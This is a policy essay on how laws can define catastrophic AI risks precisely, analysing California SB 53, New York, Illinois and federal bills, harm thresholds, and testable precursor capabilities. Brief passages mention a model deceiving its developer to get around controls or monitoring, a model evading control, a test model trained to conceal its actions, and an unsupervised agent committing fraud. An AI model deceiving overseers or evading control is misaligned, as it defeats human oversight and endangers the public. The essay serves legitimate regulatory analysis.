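# Defining the threats of advanced AI precisely enough to regulate them without banning research

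## What a legal definition of an AI threat has to do

The most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, are now subject to their own laws. They are general-purpose models that can write, program and reason about science, and that match or exceed the best models of their time. The European Union passed rules for them in 2024. In the United States, a 2023 executive order imposed reporting requirements until the next administration rescinded it, and state legislatures have since taken up the subject. Legislators worry that a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, or that its developer could lose control of it. A law against such dangers needs a threat definition, which specifies the systems, acts and harms that the law covers.

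A law about "AI" in general would probably cover too much. US federal law defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", and the Good Science Project's 2024 newsletter essay *Regulating "AI" Is Confusing* points out that the autocorrect in a twenty-year-old copy of Microsoft Word makes recommendations. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists what legal definitions must achieve under EU and US law. A definition should cover neither too much nor too little, be precise, and be understandable to people without expert knowledge. Officials should be able to apply it with the information they ordinarily have, and its wording should survive technical change. Schuett found that the usual definitions of AI clearly met only the last requirement, and recommended dropping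 the word "AI", starting from the risk, and describing whatever causes it.

### One sentence, five cases

A law written directly from the risk, such as "no one may build AI that could cause a catastrophe," would be hard to apply, though few people would dispute its aim.

A graduate student might train a small language model on a university computer to test whether a new method speeds up learning. The model can barely write a paragraph, but the method, if it works, may be used in every large model two years later. A legal definition of "AI that could cause a catastrophe" would surely exclude the student's work if it covers only models, but might include it if it also covers ideas that make later models stronger.

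A safety team might deliberately train a capable model to conceal what it is doing, to test whether the safeguards would detect it. This team would come closer than the student to breaking the letter of the rule, because it set out to build a dangerous system and succeeded. Yet anyone who fears a catastrophe should want this work done.

When a company begins a frontier training run, not even the company knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers have to be able to tell whether a duty applies to them before they must comply with it, so it makes little sense to make a duty that begins before training depend on capabilities that appear only during training.

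Another company takes a finished model that somebody else built and puts it online for anyone to download. After that, no one can recall it. The rule doesn't cover this, because the company didn't build anything.

Finally, a criminal downloads the model and uses it to break into a water utility's control systems. The criminal is the only one of these people who wants to do harm, but the rule does not apply because the criminal has not built anything either.

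### The parts of a threat definition

The one-line rule omits or leaves vague nearly everything a court would need. It does not specify which systems it covers. Schuett distinguishes three ways to define them: by technique (how developers make them), by application (what people use them for) and by capability (what they can do). None works well alone. Capability, for example, would group an industrial robot with a vending machine because both can manipulate physical objects, though only the robot is likely to crush a worker. Schuett therefore recommends combining elements. A law might cover systems that learn from labeled examples (technique) and can recognize faces (capability) when police use them (application). Each added element excludes some harmless systems, though it may also exclude a few dangerous ones.

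The act to be regulated is just as undefined, because building a model is a long process and a law may apply at any stage. Research produces methods, but often no system that anyone would use. Training is the large computation that turns a method and a mass of data into a working model. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model, for instance to write software, before or without any public release. Release makes the model available to other people, either as an online service, which the developer can monitor and switch off, or as a downloadable file, which it cannot. Use is what those people then do with the model.

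A law that applies at the research stage can prevent a danger from existing, but officials have to guess where the work will lead. If they wait until a system is in use, they know exactly what harm they face but may be too late to stop it. A law that applies only to released models doesn't cover those a company keeps for its own work. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, takes it for granted that AI is risky, as electricity and aviation are, and says the harder question is "where the risk attaches" and whether a proposed fix aims at that point.

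A legal definition needs to set a minimum level of harm for "catastrophe", or the term might cover a stock-market crash or ten thousand small frauds. Legislators have mostly used a number of casualties or a sum of money. The definition also needs to specify the causal link between the model and the harm. "Could cause" is about the weakest wording available, since a biology textbook could contribute to an attack, and so could a library or a university degree, as the Good Science Project observes. A tighter wording would require the authorities to show how much the model adds to what a person could have done without it. Frazier (2025), in *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, wants regulators to concentrate on capabilities that let malicious people do what was previously impossible or impractical, and to leave worse versions of familiar problems to existing law. Frazier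 concedes that reasonable people will disagree about borderline cases, such as whether AI's power to infer private facts is a new threat or an old one intensified.

Most serious offenses also require a particular state of mind. In descending order of blame, the grades are intention, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability applies regardless of what the person meant or knew. The criminal at the water utility intends the harm, while the company with the training run hopes to avoid it. What a developer knows about a model depends on what the developer has tested, so a law that punishes only those who knew of a danger gives companies a reason not to test for it. Strict liability removes that reason, but it also makes the safety team that deliberately built a dangerous model and locked it away as guilty as anyone else.

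The safety team therefore needs an exception, which must define who may claim it, for what work, and under what precautions. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rule by calling any training run a safety study. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends explicit exceptions, with examples, to prevent disputes over borderline cases. It also recommends that every element of a definition correspond to something an authority can observe or document, which excludes the word "could" but might allow a result on a specified evaluation.

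### Covering too much and covering too little

Even a complete definition will sometimes give the wrong result. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave the standard explanation in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), where he describes a rule as a generalization that stands in for a purpose. Legislators want responsible drivers but cannot examine everyone's character, so they set a minimum age of sixteen. This rule is over-inclusive because it covers harmless cases, such as fifteen-year-olds who would have driven carefully. It is also under-inclusive because it misses dangerous cases it was meant to prevent, such as forty-year-olds who drive recklessly. Schauer adds that larger categories are more likely than smaller ones to err in both directions.

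Nobody can judge whether a rule is too broad or too narrow without knowing its purpose. Winter and Bullock show this in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* with an old classroom example, a sign that forbids vehicles in a park. The sign is too broad if it is meant to protect visitors from diesel fumes, since many vehicles burn no diesel, and too narrow if it is meant to stop loud music, since people can carry speakers in by hand.

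Winter and Bullock also collect real cases from technology law. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American statute on driverless cars, which defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without a human's active intervention. Commentators soon noticed that automatic collision avoidance, by then common in new cars, met this definition, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write another. The definition in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was too narrow. Congress wanted royalties on devices that make digital copies of music, but it expected digital tape to take over and left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. A federal appeals court later held that the Act did not apply to the MP3 player, which copied from a hard drive, and the Act was obsolete within six years of its passage.

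People also look for gaps in legal definitions. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union later developed missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing an orbit. The treaty did not cover these missiles, but a better-worded agreement in 1979 did.

Courts are more willing to narrow a law that covers too much than to extend one that covers too little. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. Admitting a well-behaved guide dog seems a modest correction, whereas reading the sign to exclude bears and pigs looks like making a new rule. Winter and Bullock's cases fit this pattern. Read literally, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it a crime to break a website's terms of service. Judges eventually narrowed it, but only after prosecutors had charged several defendants. In the MP3 case, the judges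 acknowledged that their reading would make the statute largely ineffective, but still declined to read the text more broadly. The drafter of an AI law might therefore expect courts to give some help to a harmless experimenter whom the wording covers by accident, though probably late and after legal bills. The drafter might expect little help from them against a dangerous system that the wording leaves out.

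### Precise rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish a precise rule, such as a limit of 55 miles an hour, from an open standard, such as "drive safely". A police officer enforcing the rule only has to measure speed, while one enforcing the standard has to decide what counts as safe driving. Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of the two in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules usually cost more to write, because legislators have to decide in advance what the law requires. Standards cost more to follow and enforce, because each person has to work out what they require and a court has to work it out again afterwards. People are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

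For AI, a rule might be "evaluate every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release", and a standard might be "frontier models should be safe and secure". Schuett and colleagues compare the two approaches. A precise rule gives developers certainty and is easier to enforce, but it goes out of date quickly and encourages box-ticking. A standard adapts better, and its wording seldom covers the wrong cases because it leaves the decision about what is covered until later. The regulated company is the first to make that decision. Schuett and colleagues would still begin mostly with standards for frontier AI, under close supervision, and move toward rules as regulators learn. They say this advice assumes, among other things, that frontier developers are best placed to devise safety practices and can handle regulatory uncertainty.

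That is plausible for a handful of very large companies, but not for the graduate student, who has no lawyers and would reasonably drop the experiment if told only to avoid "unsafe" research. Penalties are another reason for precision. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". A sensible compromise is to define whom the law covers with a precise rule and to set their duties with standards. Schuett and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which the amount of computation used in training serves as a first filter and a risk assessment determines whether a developer faces further duties.

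### What the two errors cost

Suppose that 1,000 AI projects are under way, 10 of them dangerous, and that legislators are considering two draft definitions. The broad one covers 400 projects, including all 10 dangerous ones. The narrow one covers 12, of which 4 are dangerous. The last row of the table shows a third draft, which nobody has written yet.

| Draft | Projects covered | Dangerous projects covered | Harmless projects restricted | Dangerous projects missed |
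|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 400 | 10 | 390 | 0 |
| Narrow | 12 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Improved | 30 | 9 | 21 | 1 |

If *h* is the harm from restricting one harmless project and *m* is the harm from missing one dangerous project, the broad draft does 390*h* of harm and the narrow draft does 8*h* + 6*m*. The broad draft is better only if 390*h* is less than 8*h* + 6*m*. This simplifies to 382*h* < 6*m*, so a miss must do more than about 64 times as much harm as a needless restriction. Two legislators can agree on every figure in the first two rows and still want opposite laws, because one puts this ratio at 10 and the other at 300.

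Much of the argument over AI law is about this ratio, though usually nobody states a number. The size of *h* depends on what the law does to the projects it covers. If they only have to file a form, *h* is an afternoon's work, and a broad definition is easy to defend. If the law bans them, *h* is a lost project and possibly a lost medicine. The same wording can therefore be reasonable in a reporting law and indefensible in a criminal one. *m* is a probability multiplied by the damage, and nobody has good data on the probability of a catastrophe. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is a thousand expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance is one. Weak enforcement also raises the ratio needed to justify the broad draft. If the law stops only half of the dangerous projects it covers, the broad draft prevents only three more disasters than the narrow one, and the ratio needed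 doubles to about 127.

Some people would rather not estimate the ratio. According to an article in Lawfare, many scholars of regulation hold that when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can calculate the odds, policymakers may choose the policy with the best worst case, a strategy called maximin. In the example, maximin favors the broad draft, because it misses nothing. The argument is serious when the harm is irreversible, but it depends heavily on how somebody defines "nontrivial", and it assumes that the broad draft has no terrible worst case of its own. The broad draft does have one if any of the 390 harmless projects was the safety test that would have exposed a flaw in everyone else's models.

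Legislators can also change the drafts. The improved version in the table covers 30 projects, 9 of them dangerous. It is better than the narrow draft if a miss is more than 2.6 times as bad as a needless restriction, and better than the broad draft unless a miss is more than 369 times as bad. A legislator who puts the ratio at 10 and one who puts it at 300 could both vote for it. Nobody has a list of the ten dangerous projects, so drafters set thresholds on observable features that they hope go along with danger. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and advise policymakers to state the goal first, derive the threshold from it, and be ready to replace the measure itself when it stops tracking the goal.

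### Three broad positions

Some people want to ban part of AI development outright, especially work toward systems that exceed humans at most or all cognitive tasks, and a few would also ban the research that leads there. In the terms of the example, supporters of a ban regard a miss as an irreparable loss, so they would accept restricting almost any number of projects to avoid one.

Others would let frontier development continue under supervision, with testing, disclosure and outside scrutiny for the few developers at the frontier and little or nothing for everyone else. Schuett and colleagues and the California report both take this general approach. Frazier also focuses on dangerous capabilities and wants to leave "boring AI", such as scheduling software and educational tutors, to existing laws.

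The remaining position is that the law should deal with harmful uses and leave development alone. Fraud is illegal whether the fraudster uses a spreadsheet or a language model, and the Good Science Project likens limits on training computation to policing wire fraud by the amount of electricity an office building consumes. Its case rests partly on a low value for *m*, but its essay also called it almost inconceivable that a language model would make any difference to an untrained would-be bioterrorist, because written instructions were never the obstacle. A year later Frazier counted AI-guided pathogen design among the most urgent threats. The two disagree about how many of the thousand projects are dangerous, which is a question for evidence about what the models can do.

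## Defining the harm by deaths, damage and scenarios

Legislators have to decide which outcomes they want a law to prevent, even if they don't agree on how many AI projects are dangerous. California did this in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" has become the standard American wording. New York and Illinois have adopted it almost unchanged, and the main federal bill starts from it.

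Most of the duties in SB 53 depend on this definition. The largest frontier developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, summarize their assessments when they release a model, and report to the state on catastrophic risks from internal deployment. No frontier developer may make false or misleading statements about these risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law does not ban building or releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. If the definition is too narrow, developers can lawfully leave a danger out of their plans.

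### California's definition, phrase by phrase

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, gives the full wording. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model "will materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three listed things. A risk must meet all of these conditions, so each one narrows the definition.

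In negligence law, "foreseeable" generally refers to what a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated, so a developer that avoids testing its model cannot easily plead ignorance. Developers would also find it hard to call some risks unforeseeable, because the legislature listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as concerns in the law's opening findings. "Material" excludes trivial risks. The statute defines neither word and gives no probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance is presumably material and a one-in-a-billion chance is not, but developers have to judge for themselves what counts in between.

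The developer's part in the harm can be its "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. This covers a model that thieves copy from the company's servers and one that the company never releases. The contribution has to be material, but the developer need not be the main cause, so the harm can still count when a terrorist made the decision to attack. An earlier version of the New York law set a much stricter standard. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor" in it. If a release raised the chance of a biological attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the attack would be ten times as likely but still not a probable consequence of the release. Legislators sensibly dropped both tests, since a law that applied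 only when a catastrophe was probable would be of little use.

The casualty floor is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, so an incident that seriously injures 51 people meets it even if nobody dies. Summaries often refer only to 50 deaths. The statute does not define "serious injury". Property can be tangible or intangible, so destroyed data and stolen money probably count. It is less clear whether income that businesses lose during an outage counts, because a factory that stands idle for a week has not lost any property.

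The three scenarios do most of the narrowing:

- The model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

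Even an enormous harm falls outside the definition if it does not arise from one of the listed scenarios. Suppose a utility uses a frontier model to balance a power grid, the model miscalculates, and 200 people die in the blackout. Nobody built a weapon, and the model did not escape anyone's control. A human engineer who made the same mistake would not have committed murder or assault, which generally require a guilty state of mind. The legislature's findings list "malfunctions" among the sources of catastrophic risk, but the definition covers a malfunction only when it resembles a crime or an escape. The comparison with human crime is also hard for courts to apply, since they would have to imagine a human who did what the model did and then decide what that human intended.

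### How the wording changed in 2025

SB 53 succeeded a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Two analyses by legislative staff show how SB 53 changed before it passed. In July 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the definition of catastrophic risk had a threshold of more than 100 people, covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and referred to a separate list of "dangerous capabilities". By September, legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025).

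Lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50 broadened the definition, but almost every other change narrowed it. Legislators deleted "scheme, or course of conduct", merged the list of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk, and rewrote the entries. The July text defined a dangerous capability as a model's *capacity* to do something, such as "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Under the final law, the model has to be *doing* it in the incident itself, and a cyberattack counts only if no human meaningfully supervises it. The July text also covered crimes committed with "limited human intervention", including any serious or violent felony, which in California includes arson. The final text covers four named crimes, not including arson, and only when they are committed without meaningful human involvement.

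The September analysis also lists three new exemptions. One excludes risks from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from sources other than foundation models, the general-purpose models that include frontier models. The exemption covers a model that repeats a chemistry textbook, but a company can't claim it just because a competitor's model gives the same answer. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a model that gathers forty facts from forty public papers, puts them in order and corrects the user's mistakes. Each fact is public, but the finished plan may not be available anywhere in a similar form, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

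Another exemption excludes lost share value from property damage. Without it, a 0.2 percent fall in the share price of a company worth $500 billion would reach the $1 billion floor. The remaining exemption covers lawful activity by the federal government, so a military operation that uses a frontier model and kills 51 people is not a catastrophic risk under California law. This exemption does not cover state police, foreign governments or unlawful acts by federal agencies.

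### Three cases

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to find weaknesses in a hospital chain's network and write software that encrypts the patient records for ransom. Ambulances are diverted, surgeons cancel operations, and 60 patients die. SB 53 does not cover this attack, because the software is not one of the listed weapons, the gang directed the attack throughout, and the model did what its users told it to. If the gang had instead told an AI agent to extort money and left it alone for a week, the same attack would probably count. The statute does not explain how much supervision is "meaningful", so it is unclear whether the attack would count if the gang read a daily progress report. The July wording included assisting in a cyberattack, so the amount of supervision would not have mattered, but its threshold of more than 100 people would have excluded an attack that killed 60.

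The count would also be hard to prove. Many of the 60 patients were already seriously ill, and some would have died anyway. Statisticians could compare deaths during the outage with deaths in an ordinary month, but the margin of error in their estimate could leave it unclear whether the outage caused more than 50 deaths, as the law requires.

In the next case, an unsupervised AI agent defrauds 400,000 people of $3,000 each over a year. The losses total $1.2 billion, and theft by false pretense is one of the listed crimes, so the definition covers this case only if the year's fraud counts as "a single incident". A prosecutor could argue that one agent running one continuous operation is one incident. But the legislature deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from an earlier draft. A court that looked at this history would probably conclude that each fraud, or at most each batch of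 frauds, is a separate incident.

Near misses are more complicated because SB 53 uses two definitions. "Catastrophic risk" covers possible future harm, so a narrow escape is evidence that a risk is foreseeable, and a large developer has to take it into account in its plan. The duty to report to the state within 15 days covers only a "critical safety incident". Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model but has not yet hurt anyone, the developer has nothing to report under this clause. The law also sets a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death, but it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

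Developers must report one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The rule excludes tests designed to provoke such behavior, which is a sensible protection for safety researchers. But because the rule requires deception, a model that escapes its test environment through an unsecured connection may not have to be reported. The July draft required reports of stolen weights even if nobody was injured. Legislators then limited several categories to events that had caused actual harm, which gave up much of the value of incident reporting. Aviation authorities collect reports of near collisions because they are much more common than crashes, and people can learn from them before anyone dies.

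### What other laws and bills changed

Gluck's comparison shows that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in December 2025, defines catastrophic risk the same way as California's SB 53. Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The harm clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls the two "virtually identical" in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Uniform wording saves developers from writing three different risk assessments, but it also means that all three states now have the same gaps for supervised cyberattacks and slow harms.

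Federal drafters have been more willing to edit the definitions. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, largely kept the states' definition of catastrophic risk but changed what counts as a critical safety incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. H.R. 9925, the bill that followed in July, goes further. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

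The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the figures of 50 people and $1 billion but changes the weapons scenario in two ways. It adds cyber weapons, which would cover the hospital attack if the gang's software counts as one, though the bill does not define the term. It also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available", so the federal test depends on whether the help could be found elsewhere rather than on how skilled it is, as in California. This is closer to the real concern, since even basic advice can be dangerous if nobody else will give it. Read literally, though, the new wording may be too broad, because any answer a model composes for a user is new, unpublished text. A court would have to rely on the exemption for public information in a "substantially similar form", which the bill also keeps.

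The FRONTIER Act covers near misses such as stolen weights and loss of control, which it classes as critical safety incidents whether or not anyone is hurt. It doesn't cover fraud that causes harm gradually, because the harm must still come from a single incident.

The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer can demand a hearing at which, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the Secretary has to justify the order. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This wording applies to the risk, and the harm itself may be years away. If a company is about to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the risk arguably exists on the day of release, even if an attacker would need two years in a laboratory. A judge might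 hesitate to accept this reading because it makes the word "imminent" almost redundant. But if the harm itself had to be imminent, the government could act only once an attack was close, and by then nobody could recall the model.

The same word is central to a draft bill by the AI developer Anthropic, which Politico published in October 2026. The draft would let the government block a model that "imminently" risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). A cybersecurity newsletter, *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), adds that the risk has to involve biological weapons, loss of control or a cyberattack. In June Anthropic (2026) had recommended a federal definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53,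 and its framework then had a further category, which Quartz (2026) described as AI-accelerated AI development. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, credits the draft with provisions on automated AI research but argues that it would make a dangerous model very hard to block. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not also tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone.

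Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft was a translation of the company's June proposals and did not contain everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and criticizes this reply. Anthropic has since promised revisions, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

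The European Union's AI Act defines a "systemic risk" by the significant impact that the most capable general-purpose models could have on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it sets no casualty figure. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act names four such risks for developers to assess. Three resemble the American scenarios. The other is harmful manipulation, the use of a model to distort what people believe or do on a large scale, which can consist entirely of small effects on many people.

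| Law or bill | Size of harm | Causal link | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties, with no number; for most scenarios, also $500 million in damage | The model caused or materially enabled the harm | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes with limited human oversight; other harms of similar gravity |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | The developer's activity will "materially contribute" | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime; evading control |
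| New York RAISE Act (as amended) | Same as SB 53 | Same; stricter tests removed | Same |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same | Same |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, pending) | Same as SB 53 | Same | Adds cyber weapons; help has to be "not publicly available" instead of expert-level |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | More than 50 people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Risk has to be foreseeable and imminent before the government can block a model | Biological weapons; loss of control; cyberattack |
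| EU Code of Practice (2025) | No number; significant impact on the EU market or society | Risk comes from the model's most advanced capabilities | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offense; harmful manipulation |

The vetoed SB 1047 had the loosest harm clause of the American texts. It gave no number for mass casualties and ended with a catch-all for harms of comparable severity. It would probably have covered the hospital attack if a hospital chain counted as critical infrastructure and the model gave precise instructions. It would also have imposed much heavier requirements. Developers would have needed safeguards and a way to shut the model down, and they could not have released models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

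### From the size of a harm to the level of risk

A floor of 50 casualties defines how bad an outcome has to be, but not how likely. Almost any powerful technology could kill more than 50 people in some chain of events, so a law that requires anyone to act on a risk also needs a risk threshold, the highest probability of a given harm that the law allows.

Suppose an assessor has estimated the yearly probability of each of three events involving one model. Multiplying each event's probability by the number of deaths it would cause gives its expected deaths per year.

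| Event | Deaths if it happens | Probability per year | Expected deaths per year | Above the 50-person floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of an engineered pathogen | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | Yes |
| Attack on a chemical plant | 60 | 1 in 100 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Failure of an emergency dispatch system | 40 | 1 in 2 | 20 | No |

A 50-person floor excludes the dispatch failure, even though it has the highest expected toll. Excluding it may be acceptable if hospitals and emergency services already have their own regulators, but the exclusion does not mean the danger is small.

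The form of the threshold also changes the result. If a regulator requires the yearly chance of any event above the floor to stay below 1 in 1,000, the chemical plant attack breaks the limit and the pathogen does not, although the pathogen's expected toll is nearly 17 times as large. If the regulator instead allows at most one expected death per year from each kind of event, the plant attack passes and the pathogen exceeds the limit by a factor of ten. Regulators of other hazardous industries often deal with this by lowering the permitted probability as the possible death toll rises.

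The risks allowed under a per-model threshold can also add up to a large risk for society. If ten developers each run a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe every year, and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent.

SB 53 contains no such number. Large developers have to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and two companies can lawfully choose very different ones. The EU Code similarly leaves developers to set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. The FRONTIER Act instead describes risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking account of the probability and size of both.

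Under this approach, a model with large enough benefits could pass despite a substantial risk of mass deaths. Suppose an assessor values each life at $10 million and expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits a year. Those benefits would offset 2,000 expected deaths a year, so the model would pass with up to a 1-in-50 yearly chance of killing 100,000 people. A model with twice the benefits could carry twice the risk. An assessor could avoid this by giving extra weight to very large disasters, but the bill does not require it. The bill also does not address the possibility that the benefits and the risk may fall on different people.

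All of these calculations need a probability, and nobody has a good way to estimate one for AI. Insurers estimate the risk of house fires from many years of data on millions of houses. Frontier models have existed for only a few years and have not caused a catastrophe of the kind these laws describe. If the yearly probability were constant, three years without a catastrophe would be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a probability as high as 63 percent. Showing from the record alone that the probability was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such years. But the probability changes, because each new model can do things that the last one could not.

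The alternative is to break a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. For a biological attack, an assessor would need to estimate how many people want to carry one out, how many of them would use a model, how much the model would help, and how often they would succeed in the laboratory. If each estimate could be off by a factor of ten, their product could be off by a factor of 10,000. Testing models mostly helps to estimate how much the model would help. The committee's September analysis describes an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without specialized training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. This is worrying evidence about access to knowledge, but it does not show how many people would go on to make a pathogen.

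The analysis also quotes the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by nearly 100 experts, on the resulting "evidence dilemma". Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. One response is to use a vague phrase such as "foreseeable and material", which avoids a numerical limit that nobody could defend and leaves each developer to decide how much risk is too much.

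### The argument over the numbers

With a numeric floor, a judge can apply "more than 50 people" without deciding what a catastrophe is, and a company can tell roughly which outcomes its plan has to address. A floor also keeps a law about disasters from gradually expanding to cover everything AI does. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, considers a test that a court can enforce far more useful than voluntary principles. Neely is less comfortable with companies drafting the test, because they tend to set requirements they can meet.

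Some critics object to using any numbers. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports complaints that such a bill lets technology firms dictate "acceptable body counts" and put a price on human life. The complaint is partly a misunderstanding. As Neely points out, a threshold for blocking a model does not imply that smaller harms are acceptable. Homicide law still applies to a single death. But the definition does imply a price of about $20 million per casualty, because it treats 50 casualties and $1 billion as equally serious, and it does not distinguish between a death and a serious injury.

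A more substantial complaint is that these laws concentrate on hypothetical harms and ignore those AI already causes. The committee's September analysis lists deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and lost jobs among AI's existing effects, and describes the risk of widespread harm from malicious users or loss of control as less established. SB 53 deals almost entirely with the less established risks. Lowering the threshold from 50 people to 5 would do little to change this, because a biased hiring system does not fit any of the three scenarios, however many people it affects.

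Supporters can answer that discrimination, fraud and privacy already have their own laws and regulators, and that a plan for preventing pandemics is a poor way to correct a hiring system. This is a fair answer for most present harms, but it is weaker for the AI agent that steals $1.2 billion in small amounts, since the definition already covers the same kind of conduct and the same scale of damage. Restoring the words "scheme, or course of conduct" would cover that theft without turning SB 53 into a general AI law. California has no routine process for considering such a change. Its Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

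A broader definition of harm can make a law more lenient. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from the one that became law, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A lower floor for deaths or damage would give developers more risks to plan for under SB 53, but it would extend the Illinois bill's protection to more harms.

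## Defining dangerous capabilities that can be tested before harm occurs

A law meant to prevent a disaster needs something that officials can check in advance. One candidate is a precursor capability, a testable ability of an AI system that makes a catastrophe possible. Examples would be guiding a novice through producing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid's control software without human help.

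In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025) argues that a ban has to name the precursors to harm. She was responding to proposals for an international ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Some of these proposals define AGI as anything AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. Hernandez objects that a rule defined by an outcome cannot take effect until that outcome has occurred, and after extinction nobody would be left to enforce it.

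Her objection is a little too strong. "Could lead to extinction" describes a risk, which a court could in principle find while everyone is still alive. But it would be very hard to prove. The government and the developer would call experts who disagree about whether the system could kill everyone, and only a catastrophe would settle the question. If the law named a specific ability instead, the court would only have to decide whether the system has it.

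Hernandez points out that other laws already address dangerous conditions before they cause harm. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has broken in. In the United States, supplying restricted software without an export license is an offense whatever the supplier intended. Her example of European product liability fits less well because, although a manufacturer can be liable even if it took every care, it is liable only once the defective product has done damage.

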